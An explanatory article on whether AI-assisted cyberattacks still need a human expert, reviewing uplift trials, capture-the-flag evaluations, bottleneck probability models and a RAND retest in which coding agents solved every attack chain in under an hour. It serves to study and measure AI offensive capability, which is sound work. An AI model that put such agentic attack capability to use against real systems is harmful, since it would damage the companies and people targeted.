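# Do AI-assisted cyberattacks still need an expert to finish them?

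## What finishing work is and why it was thought to stop novices

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, usually to steal data, extort money or cause disruption. Most attacks take many steps, and for decades some of those steps were too hard for people without training. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write code and answer technical questions for anyone who asks. This raised the worry that people with no training might now be able to attack companies, hospitals and governments.

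Finishing work, or the last mile, is everything needed to turn a partial result, such as a bug report or a draft script, into an attack that succeeds. The reassuring view that took hold early was that a model could give a novice these partial results, but a skilled person still had to make them work. In this debate, a novice is someone with no security training, and an expert is someone who does offensive security work (breaking into systems, normally at the owner's request) for a living or at that level. AI developers have relied on versions of this view when judging how dangerous a new model is, and much of the evidence for it dates from 2023 and 2024.

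### The stages of an attack

Defenders often describe an attack as a chain of seven stages, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) organises Google DeepMind's tests of AI models around these stages.

| Stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses a target and studies its staff, software and network |
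| Weaponization | Prepares the means of attack, such as malicious software or a deceptive message |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target, for example by email |
| Exploitation | Uses a software flaw or a deceived employee to gain access |
| Installation | Sets up a lasting way back in |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for sending instructions to the machines inside |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, spies, causes damage or demands money |

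For a criminal the last stage includes getting paid, often by encrypting the victim's files and selling back the key.

Some steps in this chain have always taken more skill than others. Rodriguez and colleagues name vulnerability research (finding flaws in software), exploit development and sophisticated social engineering (tricking people into letting the attacker in) as the work that limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. An expert can take months to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed and probably does not know about. A proof of concept shows that the flaw is real, perhaps by making the program crash, but it does not give an attacker control. Turning it into a working exploit that does takes a good deal of finishing work.

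Finishing work continues after the break-in. An attacker's first point of access inside a network, called a foothold, is often a machine with nothing valuable on it, so the attacker has to move to one that matters. This is called lateral movement. Every network is different, and active defenders, the people or systems that respond to an attack as it happens, may cut the attacker off at any point.

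A bottleneck is the step whose difficulty limits how often the whole attack succeeds. Rodriguez and colleagues identified bottlenecks by combining detailed records of past breaches with a survey in which experts estimated the relative cost of each phase in historical cases. They concede that such estimates are subjective. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and Sperisen recommend that researchers concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly produce more successful attacks.

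### Chatbots, agents and the ways of testing them

A chatbot's user has to type each suggested command, read the error message and come back for more advice. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and acts on the results, inside a harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. This matters because much of finishing work consists of trying something, seeing why it failed and trying again, which an agent can do without a human for as long as it keeps track of the task.

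The most common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, a security puzzle in which the player must recover a hidden string, the "flag", to prove that the break-in worked. CTFs are cheap to run and easy to score, but they leave a lot out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models. It notes that its own self-contained tasks, built around skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, cover only some of the abilities a real attack requires. A cyber range is a more realistic test because it simulates a computer network on which people or agents can practise a longer attack.

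Neither of these measures what a beginner gains from AI. That requires a study of uplift, which is how much access to AI improves a person's results compared with similar people who don't have it. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) compares AI with existing tools such as internet search, which sets a higher bar than comparing a chatbot with no tools at all.

### Where the belief in an expert bottleneck came from

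In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said it expected AI to help with reconnaissance and social engineering, but thought it highly likely that only groups with good training data, expertise and resources would manage the more sophisticated uses. Its central judgement, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI*, was that exploit development, vulnerability research and lateral movement would "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term, so any limited uplift there would go to attackers who were already capable.

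NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, the accompanying news release, warned that AI lowers the barrier to entry for beginner criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists. Together, the two documents describe beginners who get further than before but still stop at the hard part. The forecast covered about two years, but people kept repeating it as if it were a fact about AI.

Early experiments pointed the same way, but their evidence was weak. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, AISI worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess how much easier language models made an attack for a novice. The firm's specialists broke each stage of an attack into tasks, from finding vulnerabilities to extracting stolen data, and scored the models against experts. They concluded that models might help a novice with "a limited number of tasks". AISI acknowledged that these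 were expert judgements, with no comparison group working without a model. It also found that models were wrong so often that they might set a novice back.

The same publication describes an exercise in which researchers from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, told an early agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered. In one run, the agent researched the student accurately and drafted the deceptive email, but it failed to set up an email account to send it from or build the fake university website. These were routine tasks, so finishing work need not be intellectually difficult to stop an attack.

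Test results followed this pattern through 2024. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) tested models with *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests from Meta, and found that the models needed further work before they could generate exploits proficiently. That May, AISI (2024) reported that publicly available models could solve CTFs meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones.

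Meta then ran a trial with people, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 62 volunteers from its staff. Half were offensive-security experts, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise, so these "novices" were probably far more comfortable with computers than the beginners policymakers have in mind. Each volunteer spent an hour on a challenge hosted by Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with search engines but no language model. They then spent a second hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, with Meta's Llama 3 405B available as a chatbot. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack people completed and how fast. The phases ran from scouting the network, through finding and exploiting a vulnerability, to gaining higher privileges on the machine.

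With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither difference was statistically significant. No novice finished all the phases of a challenge, with or without the model. One experienced participant found the model decent at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying which specific exploit to try, a task that counts as finishing work.

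The trial supports a weaker conclusion than its headline of "no significant uplift" suggests. Results varied so widely between people that, according to the researchers, the trial could detect only large effects, and a 22% gain would be useful if it were real. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have improved results in the second hour, while some volunteers may have been short of time or reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers. The trial does show that a 2024 chatbot did not get technically literate beginners through a whole challenge in an hour, but it cannot rule out a moderate benefit.

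The same researchers also let Llama 3 act alone in 85 runs against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. The model found open network services efficiently, but every exploitation attempt failed, and it showed no ability to keep access to a machine. The harness was basic, and Wan and colleagues warned that a user with deep security knowledge or a better set-up might achieve more.

Rodriguez and colleagues got a similar result when they tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025. The model solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges, with a limit of 30 commands for each.

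| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

The model succeeded 40% of the time on tasks that involved avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of the time on exploiting vulnerabilities. It made simple errors in commands, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations on a failed idea. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that point mainly gave attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough abilities.

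By then, the idea that AI-assisted attacks needed an expert was widely accepted. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* recalls that many discussions treated AI-enabled attacks as distant or speculative when models consistently failed challenges designed by the company's own experts. In May 2025 the NCSC renewed its forecast, judging fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027: "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop."

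### How much AI could do unaided by early 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on general-purpose AI published in February 2026, includes evidence that weakens the belief but does not disprove it. AI was automating more parts of attacks, and the review found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. One developer had reported in November 2025 that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. But nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish.

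The 80–90% figure is a share of effort, so it doesn't show how difficult the remaining 10–20% was. That remainder might have been routine approvals that anyone could give, or it might have included the few judgements on which the whole operation depended.

According to the review, autonomous attacks had not appeared because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. Their abilities were also very uneven. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. Another system placed in the top 3% of a high-school CTF but solved nothing in a professional-level one.

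Of these findings, the weakness on long sequences has become outdated fastest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could complete some tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience, up from tasks suited to someone with less than one year in 2023. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Anthropic's model was a significant improvement on simulated attacks of many steps. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports, citing Anthropic, that the model can also find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. By July, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the latest models were rapidly outpacing benchmarks built on isolated, staged challenges.

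### Three claims that people run together

The claim that AI-assisted attacks "still need an expert" may mean that a human expert must personally carry out the last steps. This is the version that reassures people, and the easiest to refute. One well-documented case of a novice completing a difficult attack with AI would show that the rule has exceptions, and a steady run of such cases would refute it.

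A weaker claim is that an attack needs expert knowledge, but that the knowledge can come from the model or a tool instead of the attacker. This is very likely true of any difficult attack, but it offers little comfort if anyone can get the model. A novice who succeeds by using an agent disproves the claim that a human expert is needed, but not this weaker claim.

The claim that experts still do better than novices with the same model is different from the claim that an attack needs an expert. If novices using some future model succeeded in three attempts out of ten and experts in eight, experts would have a large advantage but would no longer be necessary. A study that finds experts far ahead therefore does not show whether novices can finish an attack.

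The early evidence looks different if we separate the need for a human from the need for an expert. In Meta's trial no novice completed a challenge, which fits the need for a human expert, but Llama 3 also failed at exploitation when it worked alone. The model may have lacked the expertise, in which case the trial is little evidence about a model that has it. The long-sequence failures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are evidence that a human had to be there, but much weaker evidence that the human had to be an expert, since a person with no training might notice that an agent is stuck and tell it to start again.

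Beginners could also borrow other people's skill before AI. The security writer Bruce Schneier tells this history in a 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. They were partly boasting, but they had real skill. The beginners whom other hackers derisively called "script kiddies" had almost none and ran tools that others had written. As those tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew. Schneier describes this as a widening gap between skill and ability. He thinks AI is widening it much faster because models, though they still work better for skilled users, increasingly act on their own after minimal prompting.

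A beginner's successful attack is not, by itself, evidence of AI uplift, because criminals already sell one another tools and access, and the beginner might have managed with those. The relevant comparison for a novice with AI is a novice with a search engine and the attack tools already in circulation. A ready-made tool cannot easily cope with a target its developer did not foresee, or explain to its user why it failed. AISI saw early signs of AI giving that kind of help in its 2023 work, where models and web search mostly gave people the same information, but models could sometimes coach them through a problem.

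## How one hard step limits a whole attack

Suppose an attack has five steps and every one must succeed. If the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of the whole attack succeeding is the product of the chances of its steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If a beginner has a 90% chance of completing each of an attack's first four steps and a 5% chance of completing the fifth, they will get through the first four about 66% of the time. They will complete the whole attack only 5% of that, or about 3.3% of the time.

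| Help the beginner gets | Each easy step | Hard step | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Easy steps become certain | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Hard step doubles | 90% | 10% | 6.6% |
| Hard step rises to 50% | 90% | 50% | 33% |

In this example, perfect help with the first four steps would raise the attack's chance of success less than modest help with the fifth. Doubling any step's chance of success doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but a 90% step has almost no room to improve, while a 5% step could become 20 times more likely to succeed. An AI model could therefore get much better at the easy parts of hacking without adding many successful attacks, and then add many more after improving at one more task.

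Some attacks have no single dominant bottleneck. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI and other organisations, 2025) presents nine numerical models of cyberattacks. One describes a skilled ten-person gang, working without useful help from AI, that breaks into small and medium-sized companies through known flaws, steals data, encrypts files and demands a ransom. The model treats the gang's preparation as certain to succeed and uses incident data and expert review to estimate the chances of success for the other steps.

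| Step | Best estimate of success |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Finding the important systems and data | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping a channel open for instructions | 90% |
| Getting the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting files and disrupting the victim | 80% |

Each of the nine steps succeeds at least half the time, but the chance that all nine succeed is only 6.4%. Making the hardest step certain to succeed would double that chance to 12.8%, while halving the failure rate of every step would raise it to about 29%. In an attack like this, an assistant that helps somewhat with every step is therefore more useful to the attacker than one that excels at a single step.

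These estimates are rough. Criminals rarely publish their failures, and the plausible range for getting in runs from 25% to 90%.

### Many cheap attempts

An attacker who doesn't care which company pays can try many. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per target, an attacker who tries twenty targets has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one success.

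The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. Attempts that cost $100 and work 3.3% of the time average about $3,000 per success, as do attempts that cost $1,000 and work 33% of the time. Making attempts ten times cheaper can therefore matter as much as making the attacker ten times more likely to succeed. Cheaper attempts help a criminal looking for any vulnerable business much more than a spy who has to get into one particular ministry.

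*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) takes this reasoning furthest, arguing that an agent's failures, hallucinations and half-working exploits do not meaningfully constrain an attacker who has automated the work. But it assumes a technically sophisticated attacker who mainly lacks labour. Such a person can build the automated system and notice when it stops working. The argument shows why unreliable agents may be useful to experts, but it doesn't establish whether a novice could run the same operation.

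Cheap attempts also make test scores harder to interpret. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, with different spending limits per challenge. Success rates rose steadily as the limit increased. An agent that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, so a score means little unless the evaluator also reports what the attempts cost.

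Murray and colleagues estimated that each ransomware gang makes 200 attempts a year. They assumed ten gangs and a 6.4% success rate, which gives about 128 successful intrusions a year. Staff time was an important limit in their estimate, because moving through a network and finding its backups takes hours of manual work. An agent that did this work no better than the gang's own members could still increase the number of victims.

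Yet across the nine scenarios, more attempts per attacker was never the largest source of the change from adding AI. The reasons given were shortages of infrastructure and a greater risk of attracting the police. This is weak evidence against the importance of volume, because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts estimated it in the other eight.

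Repeating an attack helps only if each attempt has a separate chance of working. Suppose the 5% is the chance that a beginner's exploit works at all. If it is broken, it fails against all twenty targets, so the chance of at least one success stays at 5%. A failed attempt can also prevent another try on the same target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset after a failure from those they can't. An attacker can reset a copy of a program on their own computer, but a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, and a company's defences may block the attacker's address.

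In the five-step example, twenty independent tries at the hard step would raise the chance of passing it from 5% to 64%, and the chance of completing the whole attack to 42%. An attacker might get that many tries while developing an exploit in private, but probably not inside a monitored network. The gains shrink even with unlimited resets. When Wei and colleagues let an agent attempt CTFs up to ten times, each extra try added less than the one before.

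### Where the multiplication misleads

Steps in a real attack depend on one another. A stolen administrator's password makes several later steps easier, while a clumsy break-in may alert the defenders and make all of them harder. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that multiplying the steps' chances still gives the right result if each is the chance of a step succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. Those chances are hard to measure. A CTF score for one skill comes from a fresh start on a chosen puzzle, so multiplying several such scores does not give the chance of a complete attack, and the result could be too high or too low.

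Attackers can also get around a hard step. If two independent routes have chances a and b of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For a beginner with a 5% chance of passing the step, an alternative route with a 30% chance raises the total to about 34%. A beginner who could buy a way past the step would complete the whole attack 66% of the time, twice as often as one whose chance of passing it AI had raised to 50%.

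Attackers can buy help with some steps. Initial access brokers sell stolen logins, and ransomware operators supply the encrypting software for a share of the ransom. A step can therefore be very difficult without being a bottleneck for an attacker who has money and knows where to buy help.

Counting every step as simply a success or a failure leaves out partial successes and whether the victim pays. A gang that encrypts only half a network may still get paid, while a technically perfect attack may earn nothing because a victim with good backups can refuse to pay. Murray and colleagues estimate that only about 30% of successful ransomware intrusions end in payment, so the 128 intrusions would produce roughly 38 paid ransoms. The other victims still have to pay for recovery, so the attacker's success rate doesn't measure the harm done. Murray and colleagues' calculation also leaves out new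 defences that companies might adopt in response to AI.

### Looking for the expensive steps

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is a "cost collapse" in stages that used to take a lot of time or skill. Their method is to assemble a set of typical attack chains, find the bottlenecks in each chain, build tests for those steps, and estimate how much a model would reduce the cost of each. They compare this to measuring inflation, with a basket of attacks in place of a basket of groceries.

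In an expert survey, ten offensive-security specialists at Google estimated how many days of work and how much money a median-skilled Google specialist would need, without AI, to repeat each phase of thirteen major attacks since 2010. The attacks included the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017. Any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources counted as a bottleneck.

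| Phase | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

The survey suggests that AI could save a skilled attacker the most work in weaponization, the step of preparing the means of attack. But the costs of the steps add up, while their chances of success multiply, so making an unlikely step more reliable can help an attacker more than making an expensive step free. If weaponization takes 36% of the budget and becomes free, the attacker can launch only about one and a half times as many attacks on the same budget. Raising a step's chance of success from 5% to 50% produces ten times as many successful attacks.

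The survey is also weak evidence about beginners. A phase that takes a Google specialist 3% of the effort could stop a novice. The researchers also chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, which are poor guides to routine crime. When they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, they measured how many challenges it solved, so they had to infer where attacks might take less effort.

The bottleneck also changes with the attack. Anterola and colleagues took the chance of success at each step from a ransomware model and applied it to the takeover of a simulated corporate network. AI helped most with getting in and running code in the ransomware work, but the difficult steps in tests on the simulated network were moving between machines and getting data out. Varying the chances for those two steps alone moved the result from about 5% to about 12%.

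### From ability to actual harm

A model may be very good at a step that attackers don't need help with. This is the central argument of *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025). They say a risk assessment must also estimate how often attackers would adopt an ability and how much damage would follow. Adoption depends on whether the ability saves money, allows more attacks, needs little expertise and gets past existing defences.

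Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as their main example. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent deceptive emails and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck, but they concede that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

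Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked three chatbots 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask. Each model complied with at least 90% of them and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. They still rated the risk as moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques for people who already had technical knowledge but, in their judgement, did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks. No novices took part to test this. Their judgement also concerned chatbots, and they warned that a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training could change it.

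They discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. The arithmetic partly supports the objection, because an ability that helps an attacker little while another step blocks the attack becomes useful as soon as that step gets easier. By then it may be too late to start measuring it.

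Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate annual damage from AI ability. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, about 73% of it from low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing and common malware. They chose the inputs as illustrations, assumed that AI gave defenders no benefit, and describe the dominance of low-skill crime as a modelling choice, so the estimate cannot settle whether novices or experts are the greater danger. It illustrates how a small improvement across an enormous number of simple attacks could cause more harm than a large improvement in a few difficult ones.

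### Three tests of the expert bottleneck

Whether AI has removed the need for an expert depends on three comparisons. In a hypothetical example, AI changes the success rates on a complete attack as follows.

| Attacker | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3% | 33% |
| Expert | 30% | 80% |

Here, novices with AI outperformed experts without it, 33% to 30%. This comparison is the most direct test of whether an attack still needs a human expert, because it compares newcomers with the people who were already dangerous. For the test to work, the task must be one that experts found useful in real attacks, and both groups must have the ordinary tools that were available before AI.

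In the example, whether the gap between novice and expert users closes depends on how one measures it. The expert starts out ten times as likely to succeed as the novice and ends up only 2.4 times as likely, but the difference between their chances of success grows from 27 percentage points to 47. A wide gap shows only that skill still improves the chance of success.

If AI makes the hard step easy, another step may become the bottleneck. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of completing the hard step from 5% to 95%, and the chance for each of the other four steps stays at 90%. The whole attack would then succeed 62% of the time. But if one of those four steps was avoiding detection, and its 90% came from a test without active defenders, the true chance for that step might be 20%, and the attack would succeed only 14% of the time. Whether an expert would help depends on the new bottleneck.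 An expert might be much better than a novice at avoiding detection, but could do little more than a novice about a victim who has good backups and refuses to pay.

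## A randomised trial of novices, and the same challenges given to agents

The success rates above are hypothetical, and measuring real ones requires giving beginners a complete attack to carry out. RAND, an American research organisation, did this for AISI, which wanted to know how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues set 157 participants challenges in network operations, in exploiting operating systems, and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half of them could use AI. The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an operation from end to end, so anyone who completed a chain had also done the work of finishing the attack.

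RAND compared novices with "technical" participants, who included people with some background in cybersecurity. RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants had eight hours to work. The AI group used leading models of 2025 as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

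Uplift studies are typically randomised controlled trials (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). These trials choose at random who gets the AI, so any other difference between the groups is due to chance. RAND's design therefore avoids a weakness of Meta's 2024 trial, in which everyone worked without the model first and may have improved just from practice. RAND also had two and a half times as many participants and gave them much more time.

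| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Extra completions of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI |
| Completions of the harder chains | Almost none, with or without AI | Almost none, with or without AI |

Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence of uplift as limited. The differences in completing the chains and in speed were generally not statistically significant. In late 2025, the beginners RAND tested still could not finish a difficult attack with the best chatbots available. But a trial of this size could have missed quite a large effect, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that chatbots give beginners little help.

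### What a statistically insignificant result means

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A difference that isn't significant may still be real, but chance could plausibly explain it.

Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, which is roughly what 157 participants would allow if they were split evenly between the two tiers. Suppose also that 16 of the 40 without AI completed the easiest chain, and 23 of the 40 with it. The success rates are then 40% and 57.5%, a gap of about 18 points. The usual margin of error for a gap between two groups is

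margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Here the margin is about 22 points either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. If AI made no difference at all, luck would still produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, in about one trial in seven. That is too often to rule luck out. But a true gain of 35 points would fit the result about as well as no gain, and nobody would call a 35-point gain reassuring.

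A trial's statistical power is its chance of giving a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. With 40 people in each group and a true gain of 18 points, the power is a little over one in three. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which would take about 120 novices in each group here.

The evidence that AI helps novices more than technical people is weaker still. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may be a "skill-levelling" effect, which other studies have also found, in which AI helps the least skilled people most. The two gains differ by 13 points. If all four groups had 40 people and middling success rates, the margin of error on that difference would be about 30 points either way, because it combines the uncertainty of four success rates instead of two. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve if many of them could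 complete the easiest chain without help.

The gains also don't show whether novices with AI did better than technical participants without it, because the two groups may have started from different success rates. Even with an 18-point gain, novices may still have done worse. And if they did better, the trial still could not show that AI had replaced an expert, because the technical participants were not professional attackers.

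The speed ratios need similar caution because they describe only the people who finished. Suppose a novice would need eleven hours to complete a challenge without AI, and five hours with it, working 2.2 times as fast. Under an eight-hour limit, this novice would finish in time only with AI, and so would enter the speed comparison only in the AI group. If AI brings slower people under the limit in this way, the average time of that group's finishers goes up, and the measured ratio understates how much AI speeds up any one person.

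### Why the hardest challenges could not show an effect

The harder chains were the least suited to detecting an effect of moderate size, although they look like the more important test because they are closer to the attacks that used to require an expert. When a task is so difficult that almost everyone fails, scores bunch at zero and no longer show differences between people, which statisticians call a floor effect.

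Suppose that 2% of novices could complete a hard chain without AI and 6% could with it. In groups of 40, the expected number of successes would be about one without AI and two or three with it. Even if nobody in the group without AI succeeded, at least six of the 40 people with AI would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test. With a true success rate of 6%, that would happen only about 3% of the time, so the trial would nearly always fail to detect a threefold increase in the number of novices who can finish a serious attack.

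A row of failures also doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If none of 40 novices completes a chain, the true rate among such people could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, ten thousand people with similar abilities would include about 700 successful attackers. But near-total failure does rule out a very large effect. If the chatbots of 2025 had enabled most novices to complete the harder chains, RAND would have seen it.

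The same thing happened in a 2025 trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant effect on their main measure. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the people who had language models and 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the actual rates, they calculate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make.

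### Where the novices' gains were

Counting partial progress is one way around a floor effect. When Hong and colleagues broke their tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models was ahead at 21 of them. RAND's attack chains were series of questions, so Aguirre and colleagues could also see how far people got before they stopped. AI helped novices most with the first questions. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, in which the AI gives people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

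This is close to the NCSC's 2024 prediction that beginners would get further but still stop at the hard part. If the last step is what stops beginners, helping them get started produces few extra successful attacks. It could still produce more attackers, because some people who would have given up in the first hour keep going, learn something and come back. Aguirre and colleagues evidently take that possibility seriously, since they urge developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and advise companies to prepare for more persistent ones.

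The pattern may also understate how much AI helped with the later questions, because only people who pass the early ones get to try them. Suppose 40 novices in each group start a chain, and 20 get through the opening questions without AI and 30 with it. The extra ten would have dropped out without help, so they are probably weaker than the rest. At the next stage, ten of the 20 people without AI succeed, or 50%. In the AI group, 12 of the stronger 20 and three of the weaker ten succeed, for a total of 15 out of 30, also 50%. AI appears to have made no difference at the later stage, even though it raised the stronger people's success rate from 50% to 60%. A trial can avoid this by starting some participants partway through the chain, with the earlier steps already done for them.

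### Refusals as a drag on novices

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say that this made participants less efficient.

Refusals may explain part of the small uplift, because losing time to them can turn a success into a failure under an eight-hour limit. The trial had no group using models without safeguards, so it cannot show how large that part is. Refusals probably hurt novices most, because a novice who was relying on the model for the next step may not know what to do instead, while a technical participant can carry on with a search engine and their own knowledge. A novice is also less able to tell whether the refused step was essential to the attack.

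RAND measured the uplift from commercial chatbots with their safeguards switched on, which is useful to a developer deciding whether to release such a product. The result probably understates what the same people could do with an equally capable open-weight model, whose developer cannot enforce any safeguards. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues gave participants models with the safety classifiers (the filters that screen for dangerous content) turned off. Their result is therefore better evidence of what the models of the time could teach a beginner than of what the public could get out of them.

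### The same challenges given to agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a second study that made the first look out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on the company's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and using the models cost less than US$20 in total.

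| | Trial with people | Retest with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed the AI | Novices and technical participants | RAND's researchers |
| How the AI worked | Chatbot giving advice | Agent running commands itself |
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Models available in April 2026 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | Agents solved all of them |

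The RAND researchers kept their own expertise out of the instructions as far as they could, using straightforward prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. They gave little guidance after that, and their oversight consisted of dealing with programs that had stopped responding. They used models that anyone could pay to use. They did not need Mythos Preview, the more capable Anthropic model that was getting attention at the time and to which the company restricted access.

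In the trial, almost nobody completed the harder chains, even among technical people with AI and a full working day. The agents completed all of them. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and detecting it does not require groups of 120, so the statistical worries about the trial have little force here.

RAND switched from chatbots to agents and from 2025 models to 2026 models at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the change in results. Working as agents would probably have helped the older models too, because some of the novices' failures may have come from typing or copying mistakes, or from giving up, rather than from bad advice. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would separate the two effects. The distinction matters little for assessing the threat from present-day attackers, who can use the newer models as agents.

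Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a security finding, because if a company cleans up only partly after a break-in, the next attacker's agent may be able to continue from where the last one stopped. It also means that at least one model's time and cost would probably have been higher on a fresh copy of the target. The total was below US$20, however, so the challenges would still be cheap even if the corrected cost were several times higher.

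### From "the agent solved it" to "a novice could"

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that users without security expertise can now solve all these challenges in less than an hour, provided they can install the agent. This goes beyond what they tested, because RAND's researchers ran the retest without novices.

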